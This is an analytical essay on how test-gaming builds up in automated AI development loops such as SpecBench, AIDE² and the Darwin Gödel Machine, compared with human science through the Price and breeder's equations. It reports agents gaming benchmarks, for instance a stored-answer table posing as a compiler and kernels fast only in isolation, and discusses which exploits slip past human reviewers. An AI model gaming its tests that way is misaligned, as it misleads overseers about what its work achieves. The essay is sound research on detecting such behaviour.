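The agents' own AI reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this verdict in their final reports as important context. A developer who relied on the most lenient reviewer would have carried both papers forward.

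The rejections warrant caution. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They did release the reviews so that others can check them, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had similar weaknesses. Still, two research questions are a very small sample.

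### A compiler whose tests a person designed

SpecBench appears to offer a comparison between development with and without people. The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to pass a standard test suite had a gaming gap of 14.5 percentage points, whereas AIDE's autonomous runs on SpecBench's compiler task had a median gap of 55 points. The difference can't be credited to human guidance alone, because several other things also differed.

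Sources disagree about how much people guided the compiler's development. Zhao and colleagues write that it was developed under continuous human supervision. Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents worked in parallel "without active human intervention" for two weeks. He spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He looked for good test suites, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began to break old features while adding new ones, he introduced automatic checks to stop them. In evolutionary terms, he mostly changed the selection environment rather than intervening on individual candidates.

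Carlini's project also cost far more, at just under $20,000, compared with less than $20 for the average SpecBench run across all tasks. His compiler was also, in a sense, selected from several attempts. He had given the same project to earlier Claude models, and the first of them barely produced a working compiler. The comparison is between one successful project and the median of many ordinary runs.

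The tests favoured Carlini's compiler because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the standard suite that his agents used during development, so they were not really held out for this compiler. It passed 249 of the 299 tests (83.3%). If it passed all 150 familiar ones, it passed 99 of the other 149 (66%), and the gap on those 149 would be about 31 points instead of 14.5. That is still smaller than 55, but the advantage shrinks considerably before we account for the difference in budget.

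Carlini's work on the tests did not cover the invalid programs that account for almost all of the compiler's gap, but his account shows one clear benefit of human involvement. Linux briefly needs 16-bit code when it starts on a standard PC processor, and the agents could not make theirs small enough, so the compiler calls GCC, an existing compiler, for that stage. Carlini describes this as cheating and lists it among the limitations, even though the compiler would have passed a test that checks only whether Linux starts.

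### Inspecting the candidates that survive

People can reject a gamed result that selection by a metric would keep. Anyone who read the code of SpecBench's table of stored answers, for example, would have seen that it could not compile a new program. But this check requires reading the code, and agents write code much faster than people can read it. Reviewers who rely on the same score as the loop add nothing to the selection, and Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done.

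Closer reading also catches some faults more reliably than others. A lookup table in place of a compiler is obvious, but separate pieces of code that fail to work together can look like ordinary programming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes research tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, even a reviewer with plenty of time and full access to the logs may approve the wrong result.

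Inspection could also change which kinds of gaming spread. If reviewers reject every trick they recognise, only the tricks they miss will survive, and later agents will inherit those. This follows from the evolutionary argument, but none of these studies ran long enough to show whether it happens.

Reviewers can at least focus on the candidates that are about to be built on. In the main run of AIDE², this would have meant reading the seven accepted rewrites instead of all 99 proposals.

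## Speed: whether gaming builds up faster than in human science

A development loop can produce a new candidate in minutes, while a laboratory needs years to train a student who will pass on its methods. If the number of generations is what matters, as Hendrycks argues, gaming could build up far faster in these loops than in human science. But the buildup also depends on how much gaming a loop gains per generation and how much of that gain survives into the next project.

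### Three rates

Any measure of speed needs a starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore separates the gap between measured and true performance that exists before optimisation from the gap that optimisation adds. If G_0 is the gaming gap of the first candidate and G_n is the gap n generations later, we can define three rates:

gain per generation = (G_n − G_0) / n

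gain per year = gain per generation × generations per year

gain per dollar = gain per generation / cost of one generation

Subtracting G_0 matters because a model's first program can already have a large gap. For example, Claude Code's gap of 43 to 48 points on SpecBench is a high level of gaming, but it is not evidence that gaming increased.

Two processes can also rank in opposite orders depending on whether the rate is measured per generation or per year. Suppose that a loop gains a hundredth of a point per generation and runs ten generations a day, while a field of science gains one point with each five-year generation of students. The field is a hundred times worse per generation, but it gains only 0.2 points per year, while the loop gains about 37.

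This conversion assumes that the gain per generation is steady and that each generation keeps the previous one's gains, but neither assumption holds up well in practice.

### How long a generation takes

Karpathy's autoresearch is among the fastest loops. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. The same changes made a larger model train 11% faster, so at least some of the progress was real.

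Loops that rewrite agents are slower and cost more. The DGM took about two weeks and about $22,000 to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, working on two at a time. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a newer estimate of about $13,000 for a DGM run on SWE-bench and $1,500 for one on Polyglot.

The times per candidate in the table are the length of a run divided by the number of candidates, except for SpecBench, where the time is a limit the team set. The figures for human science are rough estimates.

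| Process | Time per new candidate | Length and yield of a run | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | About 4 minutes | 2 days, 700 experiments, 20 improvements | Not reported |
| SpecBench search | At most 10 minutes (20 for compilers) | Typically 2 to 4 hours | About $2 to $51 on average, depending on the agent |
| DGM on SWE-bench | About 4 hours | About 2 weeks, 80 agents | About $13,000 to $22,000 |
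| AIDE² | About 2 hours | 8 days, 99 proposals, 7 accepted | Not reported |
| Academic training | About 4 to 7 years per doctorate | A career of 30 to 40 years | Varies widely |

The SpecBench costs are approximate. Zhao and colleagues report each agent's cost and number of runs, which give averages of $51 per run for Codex, $3 for Claude Code and $2 for OpenCode. But these figures add up to 134 fewer runs and about $5,400 less than the reported totals. The average run also took about 1.3 hours of computing, less than the typical 2 to 4 hours.

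How much faster the loops are depends on what we count as a generation. If a human generation is a five-year doctorate, autoresearch is about 640,000 times as fast when every experiment counts, and about 18,000 times as fast when only the 20 improvements do. AIDE² accepted a rewrite every 27 hours on average, which makes it about 1,600 times as fast. Counting only accepted changes is fairer, because a rejected candidate has no descendants. Researchers also copy methods from published papers, which can take months instead of years, so using a doctorate probably exaggerates the difference.

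Running more loops in parallel increases the total amount of gaming more than its speed. A hundred separate loops will produce more gamed programs than one, but no single lineage evolves faster as a result. The loops speed each other up only if they exchange code or records. A yearly total for the whole field would also require counting the research agents inside the large AI companies, but each study of these loops describes only one or a few systems.

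### From step 10 to step 100

The most direct measurement of gaming over time is in an appendix to *SpecBench*, which presents an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' work. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had to write faster replacements for existing code in 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench. The tasks covered common neural network components, such as activation functions, normalisation layers and attention operations.

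An agent ran a 100-step tree search, guided by the kernel's speed in isolation. The team ran each task three times per model in each of five configurations, four of which added a form of self-critique. The team then tested the kernels in complete training runs of common types of model to find out whether the gains were real.

A kernel counted as gaming if it ran faster than the original code in isolation but either failed in training or did not speed it up. Zhao and colleagues report that gaming rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. They see this as a compounding process in which early steps find most of the real gains and later steps increasingly select kernels that exploit the measurement.

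It is not entirely clear what these two percentages measure. In one place the team calls them the percentage of reward hacking, in another the fraction of tasks with a visible gain but no real one, and elsewhere the gap between success on the visible measure and success on the real one. If V is the share of tasks with a visible gain and R the share with a real gain, then

V − R = share with only a visible gain − share with only a real gain

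so the descriptions agree only if no kernel speeds up training without also being faster in isolation.

The 57.8% at step 100 is also lower than other figures from the same study. Of all KernelBench cases, 73.8% counted as gaming, and the lowest rate for any configuration was 59.1%. Every configuration ran for 100 steps, so the 57.8% must come from a different calculation or a different set of runs.

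A larger problem is that the share of tasks counted as gaming can rise even if no candidate inherits a trick. In an invented example, three quarters of visible gains fail in training, however long the search has run. If 35% of tasks have a visible gain at step 10 and 77% have one at step 100, the share counted as gaming rises from about 26% to 58%. The search finds more real and more false gains, but its tendency to game stays the same. Measuring, at each step, the share of visible gains that are not real would be more informative. Even a rise in that share would not establish inheritance, which requires tracing an exploit through successive versions of a kernel.

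The criterion also leaves no margin for noise. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that really halves this time speeds up training by only 1%. A small timing error could hide that gain and cause the kernel to be counted as gaming. When Srikanth and colleagues adapted the test for AIDE², they required an isolated speed-up of more than 2%. They then counted a kernel as gaming if it kept less than half of that speed-up in training or crashed there. This reduces the effect of noise in the isolated timing, but may not reduce the problem with small operations.

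Taken at face value, the figures show gaming growing more slowly as the search continues, so "compounding" is too strong a word for it. The original code has no speed-up and cannot count as gaming, so the share starts at zero. It rises by about 2.6 points per step over the first ten steps, and by about 0.35 points per step over the other ninety. Some slowing is inevitable because the share cannot exceed 100%, but that limit doesn't fully explain the difference. If every task still free of gaming had a constant 3% chance per step of acquiring an exploit, the share would be about 26% at step 10 and 95% at step 100. Perhaps some kernels are easy to game and agents do so early, while the rest offer little opportunity.

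### Longer searches on SpecBench

The main SpecBench experiments also tracked the gaming gap at each step, using newer agents and whole programs instead of kernels. Zhao and colleagues plotted the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs) to show typical cases and the 90th percentile to show severe ones.

More search did not remove the gap. In typical cases, OpenCode had the largest gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, which clearly grew in the later steps. The severe cases persisted throughout and often got worse.

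Selection on the visible score does not easily explain the differences between search strategies. The typical gap grew late in the search with both AIDE and Linear, even though Linear ignores scores. The curve was flatter with autoresearch, which selects strictly on the visible score. If selection were the main cause of the growth, we would expect Linear to have the flattest curve. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated refinement adds fixes for single features without improving the parts of the program that the features share. That could happen with or without selection between steps.

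Autoresearch's curve may be flat only because nothing can replace a program with a perfect visible score. The gap would then stop changing, possibly at a high level. Codex's largest gap, for instance, came with autoresearch.

Some of the gap's growth also comes from how the gap is measured. The agents start from code whose functions are mostly empty, so the gap presumably begins near zero. If an agent's held-out score were always four fifths of its visible score, its gap would grow from 0 to 20 points as its visible score rose from 0 to 100%, even if the agent worked the same way throughout.

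Once the visible score reaches its maximum, however, the gap can grow only if the held-out score falls, so late growth is more worrying than early growth. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a similar warning sign: a step at which measured performance rises while independently assessed performance falls. Checking for such steps in SpecBench would require tracking the two scores separately within each run, since the average gap can hide them.

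### Fifty years of statistical power

The longest record for human science in this debate concerns statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, mainly in the social and behavioural sciences. They took 25 from two earlier meta-analyses and found the other 19 by searching later papers that cited one of those meta-analyses. Each review estimated how likely the studies it covered were to detect a small effect (a difference of 0.2 standard deviations).

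The average power was 0.24, so a typical study would miss about three out of four real small effects. Power showed no sign of a trend over the five decades, and the year of a review accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation (R² = 0.00097).

This record shows that a poor practice persisted despite repeated criticism. It does not show the decline that the 2016 simulation predicts for laboratories that start with careful methods. Power may have fallen before 1960 and then stayed low, or it may never have been higher. There are also too few reviews to exclude a moderate trend. If we treat the reviews as independent, the data are compatible with a correlation between year and power of up to about 0.3 in either direction.

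Publication bias makes the record harder to interpret. Smaldino and McElreath note that their figures may overestimate power, because the reviews cover only published studies and journals prefer positive results. They add that the same preference could hide a real improvement. If studies with higher power produced more negative results, journals would reject them, and the published record would look unchanged even though some laboratories had improved.

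Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that other features of human science have changed quickly. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte found that the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more frequent in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, between 1974 and 2014, a rise of more than 8% a year. Another study found that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had an average of 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. Neither figure measures the quality of research, and larger teams explain some of the growth in publications. But both suggest that human science can change well within one career when the change takes little effort and makes a researcher look more successful.

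The human rate therefore depends heavily on which trait we pick. A better counterpart to the gaming gap would be the share of published findings that fail to replicate, measured decade by decade. That share would be hard to reconstruct because researchers have tried to replicate less than 1% of work in psychology, according to an estimate that Smaldino and McElreath quote.

Smaldino and McElreath's simulation doesn't show how fast gaming builds up in human science either. In each time step, one of the 100 laboratories closes and a new one replaces it, so 100 steps produce as many replacements as there are laboratories. The simulations ran for a million steps, or 10,000 rounds of 100 replacements. If each round took ten years, that would be 100,000 years of science. Much of the decline may come early, but its speed depends on how often and how far methods mutate, and Smaldino and McElreath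 chose those values for illustration.

### What slows the loops

Testing a candidate usually costs more than writing it. Srikanth and colleagues found this in AIDE², and testing also accounts for most of the DGM's cost. According to *Group-Evolving Agents*, testing on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Loops that finish quickly can still be expensive to study. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), another project on self-improving agents, one full run took 2 to 8 hours, but the experiments together cost about $100,000.

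*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) examines one way around this, which is to predict how code edits will score before running them. Good predictions could make each generation much shorter, but the predicted score would be another imperfect measure that candidates could exploit.

Faster loops are probably also more prone to gaming because narrow tests take less time to run. Timing a kernel in isolation is much quicker than training a model with it, and a few tests of single features run faster than a large suite that combines them. The fastest loops will therefore tend to have the narrowest tests. Human scientists have a similar incentive to run small studies, since they take less time than large ones.

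Plateaus slow the loops further. In the main run of AIDE², the first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, but the next five took an average of 16 steps each. In the DGM, gains tapered off quickly when the original agent did all of the rewriting.

Some of this slowing is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that candidates inherit nothing and each has a quality drawn at random from the same range. The second candidate then has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. For a starting agent followed by 99 rewrites, the expected number of new incumbents is

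1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

and ten times as many rewrites would add only about 2.3 more. The three AIDE² runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The similarity does not make the improvements unreal, because they carried over to other benchmarks. But the number of accepted rewrites is not in itself a sign that improvements, or tricks, are accumulating. Producing candidates faster also does not bring a proportional increase in the number of generations that leave descendants.

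Tricks for a particular task stop accumulating when the task ends. Each new AIDE² run on a task starts from the original program, so an exploit in a solution disappears unless a longer-lasting channel, such as the scaffold, carries it forward. For this reason, we cannot estimate a year's gain by multiplying the gain per step by the number of steps. At four minutes per step, a year contains about 130,000 steps, so a gain of 0.35 percentage points per step would add up to about 46,000 points, but the share being measured cannot exceed 100%.

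Restarts during a run have a similar effect, because a fresh draft does not inherit the code of earlier attempts. However, a loop that selects for performance may avoid restarts. AIDE² rejected one rewrite that had the agent decide whether to keep refining a program or start again. That rewrite scored 0.078 below the incumbent, a gap far larger than the usual noise. AIDE₈₅ switches its best program to a new strategy, which keeps any trick already in that program. A single rejected rewrite is weak evidence, since a different rule for restarting might have done better.

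### What the measurements cover

Of the three rates, only the gain per generation has been measured directly, and mainly within single tasks. On the kernel tasks, the share of gaming increased with the number of steps, though there are doubts about what that share means. On SpecBench, the growth in gaming varied with the agent and the strategy. In the only scaffold lineage measured, from AIDE², the rate of gaming on kernel tasks instead fell from 55% to 32% over seven accepted rewrites, or about three points per rewrite.

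The increase in gaming per dollar is harder to estimate. The average SpecBench run cost about $19, so a program with a large gaming gap is cheap to produce. But the gap may have been there from the first step, so the cost of a run doesn't measure how much gaming increased per dollar. The published costs also don't cover the kernel experiment, which used other models. More spending doesn't necessarily mean more gaming, either. Carlini's compiler cost far more than an average SpecBench run, but its gap was comparatively small.

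Nobody appears to have measured the gain per year for research agents. Researchers could measure it by running the same hidden tests on successive versions of an agent over many months, keeping the underlying model fixed in some comparisons to separate changes in the scaffold from changes in the model. The result would still be difficult to compare with human science. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against comparing gaps between unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and there is no obvious way to convert statistical power into a rate of kernels that fail in training.

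Development loops have shorter generations than human science, so gaming may build up faster in them. But this is an inference, and it depends on how much gaming carries over from one task or agent version to the next.

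## Strength: how much of the change selection can explain

When gaming becomes more common along a lineage, the cause may be selection, transmission bias or luck. The cause matters because changing how a loop chooses candidates does little to correct a bias in how the agent edits them. Biologists separate these causes with an equation that George Price derived around 1970.

### The Price equation

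The equation describes how the average of a trait changes from parents to offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, and z̄ is the average over all parents. A parent's fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. The change in the trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, which measures selection, plus the average change during copying, weighted by the parents' fitness, which measures transmission bias.

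Suppose that a loop has ten agents, of which two game their tests (z = 1) and eight do not (z = 0). Each gaming agent leaves two offspring and each honest one leaves one. Editing turns 5% of the honest agents' offspring into gaming ones and removes the trick from 20% of the gaming agents' offspring. The average is 1.2 offspring per agent, so w is 1.67 for a gaming agent and 0.83 for an honest one. The two terms are

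selection = 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.2 = +0.133

transmission = 0.2 × 1.67 × (−0.20) + 0.8 × 0.83 × 0.05 = −0.033

Gaming therefore rises from 20% to 30%. Selection adds 13.3 percentage points and transmission removes 3.3.

This editor has no overall tendency to reduce gaming. If every agent left the same number of offspring, the edits would remove the trick from 4% of the population and add it to another 4%, and gaming would stay at 20%. The edits lower gaming by 3.3 points only because selection has produced more gaming offspring for them to change. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection, in a form that separates the two effects. One part of the transmission term is the average change that copying would cause without any selection (zero in this example), and the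 rest depends on whether fitter parents change more. Developers could estimate the first part by having a model edit randomly chosen agents and counting how many gain or lose a trick.

If the same rates continue for many generations, gaming levels off at about 63%. At that level, selection still adds 14 points each generation but the edits remove just as many, so gaming can hold steady even under strong selection for it.

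The equation is an identity, so it holds for any finished round but can't be used to predict the next. Gardner considers it useful because it defines selection in general. He mentions critics who compare it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, and replies that somebody new to football needs to know exactly that.

Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore cannot change a trait that is the same in every candidate, such as a flaw that all the programs share, even if the trait has a large effect on the score.

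The covariance includes the effects of luck because it uses the number of offspring that parents actually had. If a gaming agent gets a good score by chance, its extra offspring count as selection for gaming. Gardner notes that biologists often use the expected number of offspring instead, to remove such chance effects. The distinction matters a great deal for loops like AIDE², which have only one parent at a time. When a gaming agent replaces an honest incumbent, the rate of gaming jumps from 0 to 100% in one step, and only repeated runs could show how much of that jump to expect.

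An archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) suits the calculation better, because it contains many agents and records each one's parent. Researchers would only have to test every agent for gaming. Systems in which the editor sees records from many agents are harder to analyse, because nobody knows how much each record influenced the new version.

### Different causes behind the same trend

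Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulates singers to show how misleading a trend can be. Each generation has 1,000 new singers, who each learn from five singers in the previous generation. Over 20 generations, the songs become simpler and more predictable.

Nettle simulates three populations in which songs become simpler along almost identical curves. In the first, singers with simple songs attract more learners, so selection explains the change. In the second, learners pick their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, the population admires complicated songs, and the most skilled singers attract the most learners. Songs still become simpler because learners lose more complexity by forgetting than selection adds.

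Nettle expects transmission bias to matter more in culture than in genetics. DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes, whereas people usually imitate each other for a purpose and change what they copy in consistent directions. Development loops copy unedited code exactly, like DNA, but the language model that makes the edits may, like people, favor certain changes. If its edits tend toward gaming, gaming could increase along a lineage even while the loop selects against it.

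The most direct way to separate the causes is to switch selection off. The version of the DGM without an archive nearly did this by always editing the latest working agent. It improved only about a tenth as much as the full system on SWE-bench, which suggests that the rest of the improvement depended on the choice of parents. The comparison is rough, because this version also could not return to older agents, and a single run can turn out badly by chance.

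The closest comparison for gaming is Claude Code on SpecBench, where the gap hardly depended on selection between steps. Selection can apparently be essential for progress in one loop and have almost no effect on gaming in another.

AIDE² provides some evidence about whether edits tend to make an agent better or worse. Srikanth and colleagues describe a sample of rejected rewrites whose grades were 0.004 to 0.090 below the incumbent's. If most edits make an agent worse, the incumbent could improve only because selection overcame this harmful transmission bias. But the incumbent's grade probably includes some luck, so the typical rewrite may be less harmful than it looks.

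### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders want to know how much better the next generation will be if they breed only from the best animals. The standard answer is the breeder's equation, a special case of Price's:

R = h² · S

The selection differential S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes that the covariance in the Price equation is the same quantity. The heritability h² is the share of that difference that offspring are expected to inherit, and the response R is the resulting change in the next generation.

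*The Price Equation Program* makes a similar division for fitness itself. Part of the variation in fitness comes from inherited differences and part from circumstances that parents don't pass on, and only the inherited part contributes to lasting change. In a development loop, a lucky score is such a circumstance. Editing causes a further loss, because it can damage whatever made the parent good. For a loop we can therefore write

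response = apparent lead × share that is real × share that survives editing

The table shows this for the best of 100 agents whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors are for a test on which agents solve about half the tasks.

| Test | Error in each score | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Offspring's lead if half survives editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
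| Perfect measurement | None | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 60 tasks | 6.5 points | 20.6 points | 7.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 15 tasks | 12.9 points | 34.7 points | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |

With 15 tasks, the winner seems to be 35 points better than average, but its offspring are only about two points better. The assumption that half survives is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues' correlations between agents and their descendants cannot replace it, because they don't separate noise from damage caused by editing.

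Noise also weakens selection for gaming. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to an agent's visible score, and a gaming agent and an honest agent come from the same range of true quality. The gaming agent would win 92% of comparisons with perfect measurement, but 81% with a 60-task test. Adding visible tests of the same kind would therefore strengthen selection for both the trick and real skill. For large exploits, such as SpecBench's table of stored answers, the noise hardly matters.

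### Seven acceptances and pure chance

As calculated earlier, luck alone would produce about 4.2 acceptances in a run of 100 equally good agents. The three AIDE² runs had seven, two and four.

Seven acceptances is somewhat high, but a run of pure noise would have at least that many about 11% of the time. Among three such runs, the chance that at least one reaches seven is about 30%. Timing provides slightly more evidence, because lucky records become rarer as a run goes on. Noise alone would produce an average of 0.7 acceptances in the second half of a run, and the main run had two, at steps 63 and 85. The chance of getting at least two from noise is about 15%.

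Crashed proposals change these figures, because they get no grade and cannot set a record. If half of the 99 rewrites had crashed, pure noise would produce about 3.5 acceptances on average, and the chance of seven or more would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes that all agents are equally good, which is unrealistic. AIDE₀ was a stripped-down agent, which may have made the early acceptances easy. But if most rewrites are worse than the incumbent, lucky acceptances should be rarer than calculated.

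Acceptance counts are therefore weak evidence for or against real improvement, so better evidence has to come from the outside benchmarks. The table gives the scores that Srikanth and colleagues report, with one standard error. The last two columns divide the change between two agents by the standard error of that change. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Change from AIDE₀ to AIDE₄₇, in standard errors | Change from AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅, in standard errors |
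|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 6.7 | −0.7 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The improvement up to step 47 is convincing. It appears on all four benchmarks, although the weather result comes from only three runs on a single task. The last two accepted rewrites have much weaker support, because AIDE₈₅ is clearly ahead of AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench. One or both of them may have added little outside contest problems.

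Srikanth and colleagues also ran the first and last agents, AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅, with two stronger language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to see whether the gains depended on the model used during selection. AIDE₈₅ still scored higher than AIDE₀ with both models, but with Fable 5 on MLE-Bench the difference was within one standard error. On ALE-Bench, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE₈₅, slightly more than Fable 5 did with AIDE₀ (1,796) on the same budget. Luck in the original grades could not produce these results, because they come from new runs.

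Grading each of the seven accepted agents again with new random seeds would directly check the individual acceptances. A rewrite accepted by luck would tend to lose its advantage over its parent.

### How much one choice can supply

Selection can only use what the editor offers, and information theory puts a limit on how much a single choice adds. Suppose that a loop keeps the best of n independent candidates. The winner's score has a different distribution from that of a randomly chosen candidate, and the relative entropy, a standard measure of such differences, is

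D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, the limit is 3.6 natural units, or 5.2 bits, about as much information as five yes-or-no answers. The limit grows slowly with n, reaching only 11.8 bits for the best of 10,000 candidates.

These figures also limit how far selection can shift a trait. If the trait is normally distributed, its average cannot move by more than √(2D) standard deviations in one round, where D is measured in nats. For 100 candidates the limit is 2.7 standard deviations. Keeping only the highest scorer comes close, since its score is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

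If an editor produces a certain exploit once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 9.5% chance that at least one of 100 candidates contains it. For an exploit that appears once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.01%. A loop with a blind source of variation would have to build such a rare exploit from simpler ones, each of which raised the score.

A language model can write an entire exploit in one edit. SpecBench's table of stored answers had 2,900 lines. Even if each line represented only one yes-or-no decision, selection at 5.2 bits per round would need more than 500 rounds to specify them all. The comparison is crude, because many of those decisions have no effect on the score. But it suggests that the model supplies complicated exploits and selection determines which of them survive and spread.

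The editor can also learn about the tests without selection. In AIDE², each decision to accept or reject supplies at most one bit, or at most 99 bits over the main run. But the outer-loop agent also reads the earlier grades, and its reviewer explores the files from each evaluation in several steps. Much more information about the tests could reach the next version this way, even under a stricter acceptance rule.

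*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* examines how much information about a validation set ends up in an agent's final strategy, and whether compression can reveal it. The reasoning is that a strategy that still works after being reduced to a few tokens has little room for the quirks of particular examples. If it stops working when compressed, it may have depended on them. Compression would be a useful check on overfitting, but it could miss a simple exploit, such as an instruction to skip the slow part of a test, because that also fits into a few tokens.

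### The incentive in the 2016 simulation

How strongly a loop selects for gaming also depends on how much gaming pays. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation we can calculate this exactly. Each laboratory has an effort level e between 1 and 100. More effort prevents false positives but slows the work down. With W for power, the probability that the laboratory detects a true effect, the model uses

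h = 1 − 0.2 · log₁₀ e

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

P(positive) = bW + (1 − b)α

where h is the chance of starting a study in each time step, α is the false-positive rate, and b is the share of new hypotheses that are true, which the simulation sets at 0.1. Journals in the model always accept positive results on new hypotheses and never accept negative ones. Laboratories begin with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. If power stays the same and effort falls to its minimum of 1, the results are as follows.

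| Per laboratory and time step | Effort 75 | Effort 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 0.625 | 1.000 | 1.6 |
| Share of studies with a positive result | 12.5% | 68.0% | 5.4 |
| Publishable findings | 0.078 | 0.680 | 8.7 |
| True findings | 0.050 | 0.080 | 1.6 |
| False findings | 0.028 | 0.600 | 21 |

The careless laboratory publishes 8.7 times as much, but 88% of its findings are false. It still publishes more true findings because it works faster, so it would look better to anyone who counted only discoveries.

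The total incentive is very large, but each step towards it is small. A typical mutation changes effort by about one unit, and a laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes only 0.6% more than one with 75. Over a normal lifespan of 100 time steps, that is an advantage of 0.05 publications on a total of about eight, far less than the variation due to luck. Selection in the simulation takes many generations because these small differences have to accumulate. A research agent's editor could go from careful to careless work in a single rewrite and gain the whole advantage at once.

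Smaldino and McElreath also examined why punishing failed replications doesn't remove the incentive. In a simplified version without evolution, a laboratory lost 100 times the value of the original publication when a replication failed. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals. Since the full model lets the most successful laboratory in a random sample of ten reproduce, it favors risky methods that occasionally produce very high totals. A loop that keeps only the top scorer has the same weakness, and occasional audits may not correct it if some candidates that game the score get through.

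The equivalent measurement for research agents would compare how many descendants gaming and honest candidates leave. In the earlier, extreme example of SpecBench's two C programs, the table of stored answers would have roughly a 1.7-fold advantage under the DGM's formula and an unlimited one under a greedy rule. The incentive to game therefore depends heavily on the selection rule, even when the scores are the same.

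Gaming can also gain only so much on many benchmarks, because a program cannot pass more than 100% of its tests, whereas a laboratory can always publish another paper. As programs that don't game the tests approach that limit, gaming can raise the score by less. The incentive remains for measures without a fixed maximum, such as the speed of a kernel.

### Years of reusing the same test sets

The history of machine learning gives the best reason to expect weak effects. For years, researchers have compared models on the same public test sets, kept the methods that scored well and built new ones from them. If selection on a fixed test easily produced false progress, we should see it on these benchmarks.

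For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a larger margin. That margin should have shrunk if years of selection had mainly favored models that fit quirks of the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

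*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and a separate part decides the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The information limit helps explain these results. If a process learns I natural units of information about a test with N independent examples, the average inflation of a success rate is at most

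√(I / 2N)

With 99 yes-or-no decisions and 10,000 test images, the limit is about 6 percentage points, and the inflation will often be much smaller. With the same number of decisions and only 60 tasks, the limit is 76 points, which is too high to be useful. Agent loops often use such small sets because each test is expensive. They can also run hundreds of experiments in a couple of days, while competitions usually restrict daily submissions. An agent that reads error messages and test outputs receives far more than one bit per attempt.

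The evidence from agents is mixed. In *AIRA_2* (2026), Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that using the same validation data to guide the search and choose the final solution inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. But their experiment with hidden labels, described earlier, showed little sign of overfitting, which agrees with the 2019 studies. The outside benchmarks also show little sign of it for AIDE², at least up to step 47.

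The studies of reused test sets checked performance on new examples of the same kind as the old ones, and many of the exploits in research agents would pass such a check. A GPU kernel that is fast only in isolation will still be fast in isolation on new inputs, and a program whose features fail to work together will still pass new tests of single features. The studies are good evidence that selection often produces little overfitting to a large random sample, but they cannot rule out strong selection for a trick that works on every test of the same kind.

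## Selection on hidden scores: when keeping the best lowers gaming

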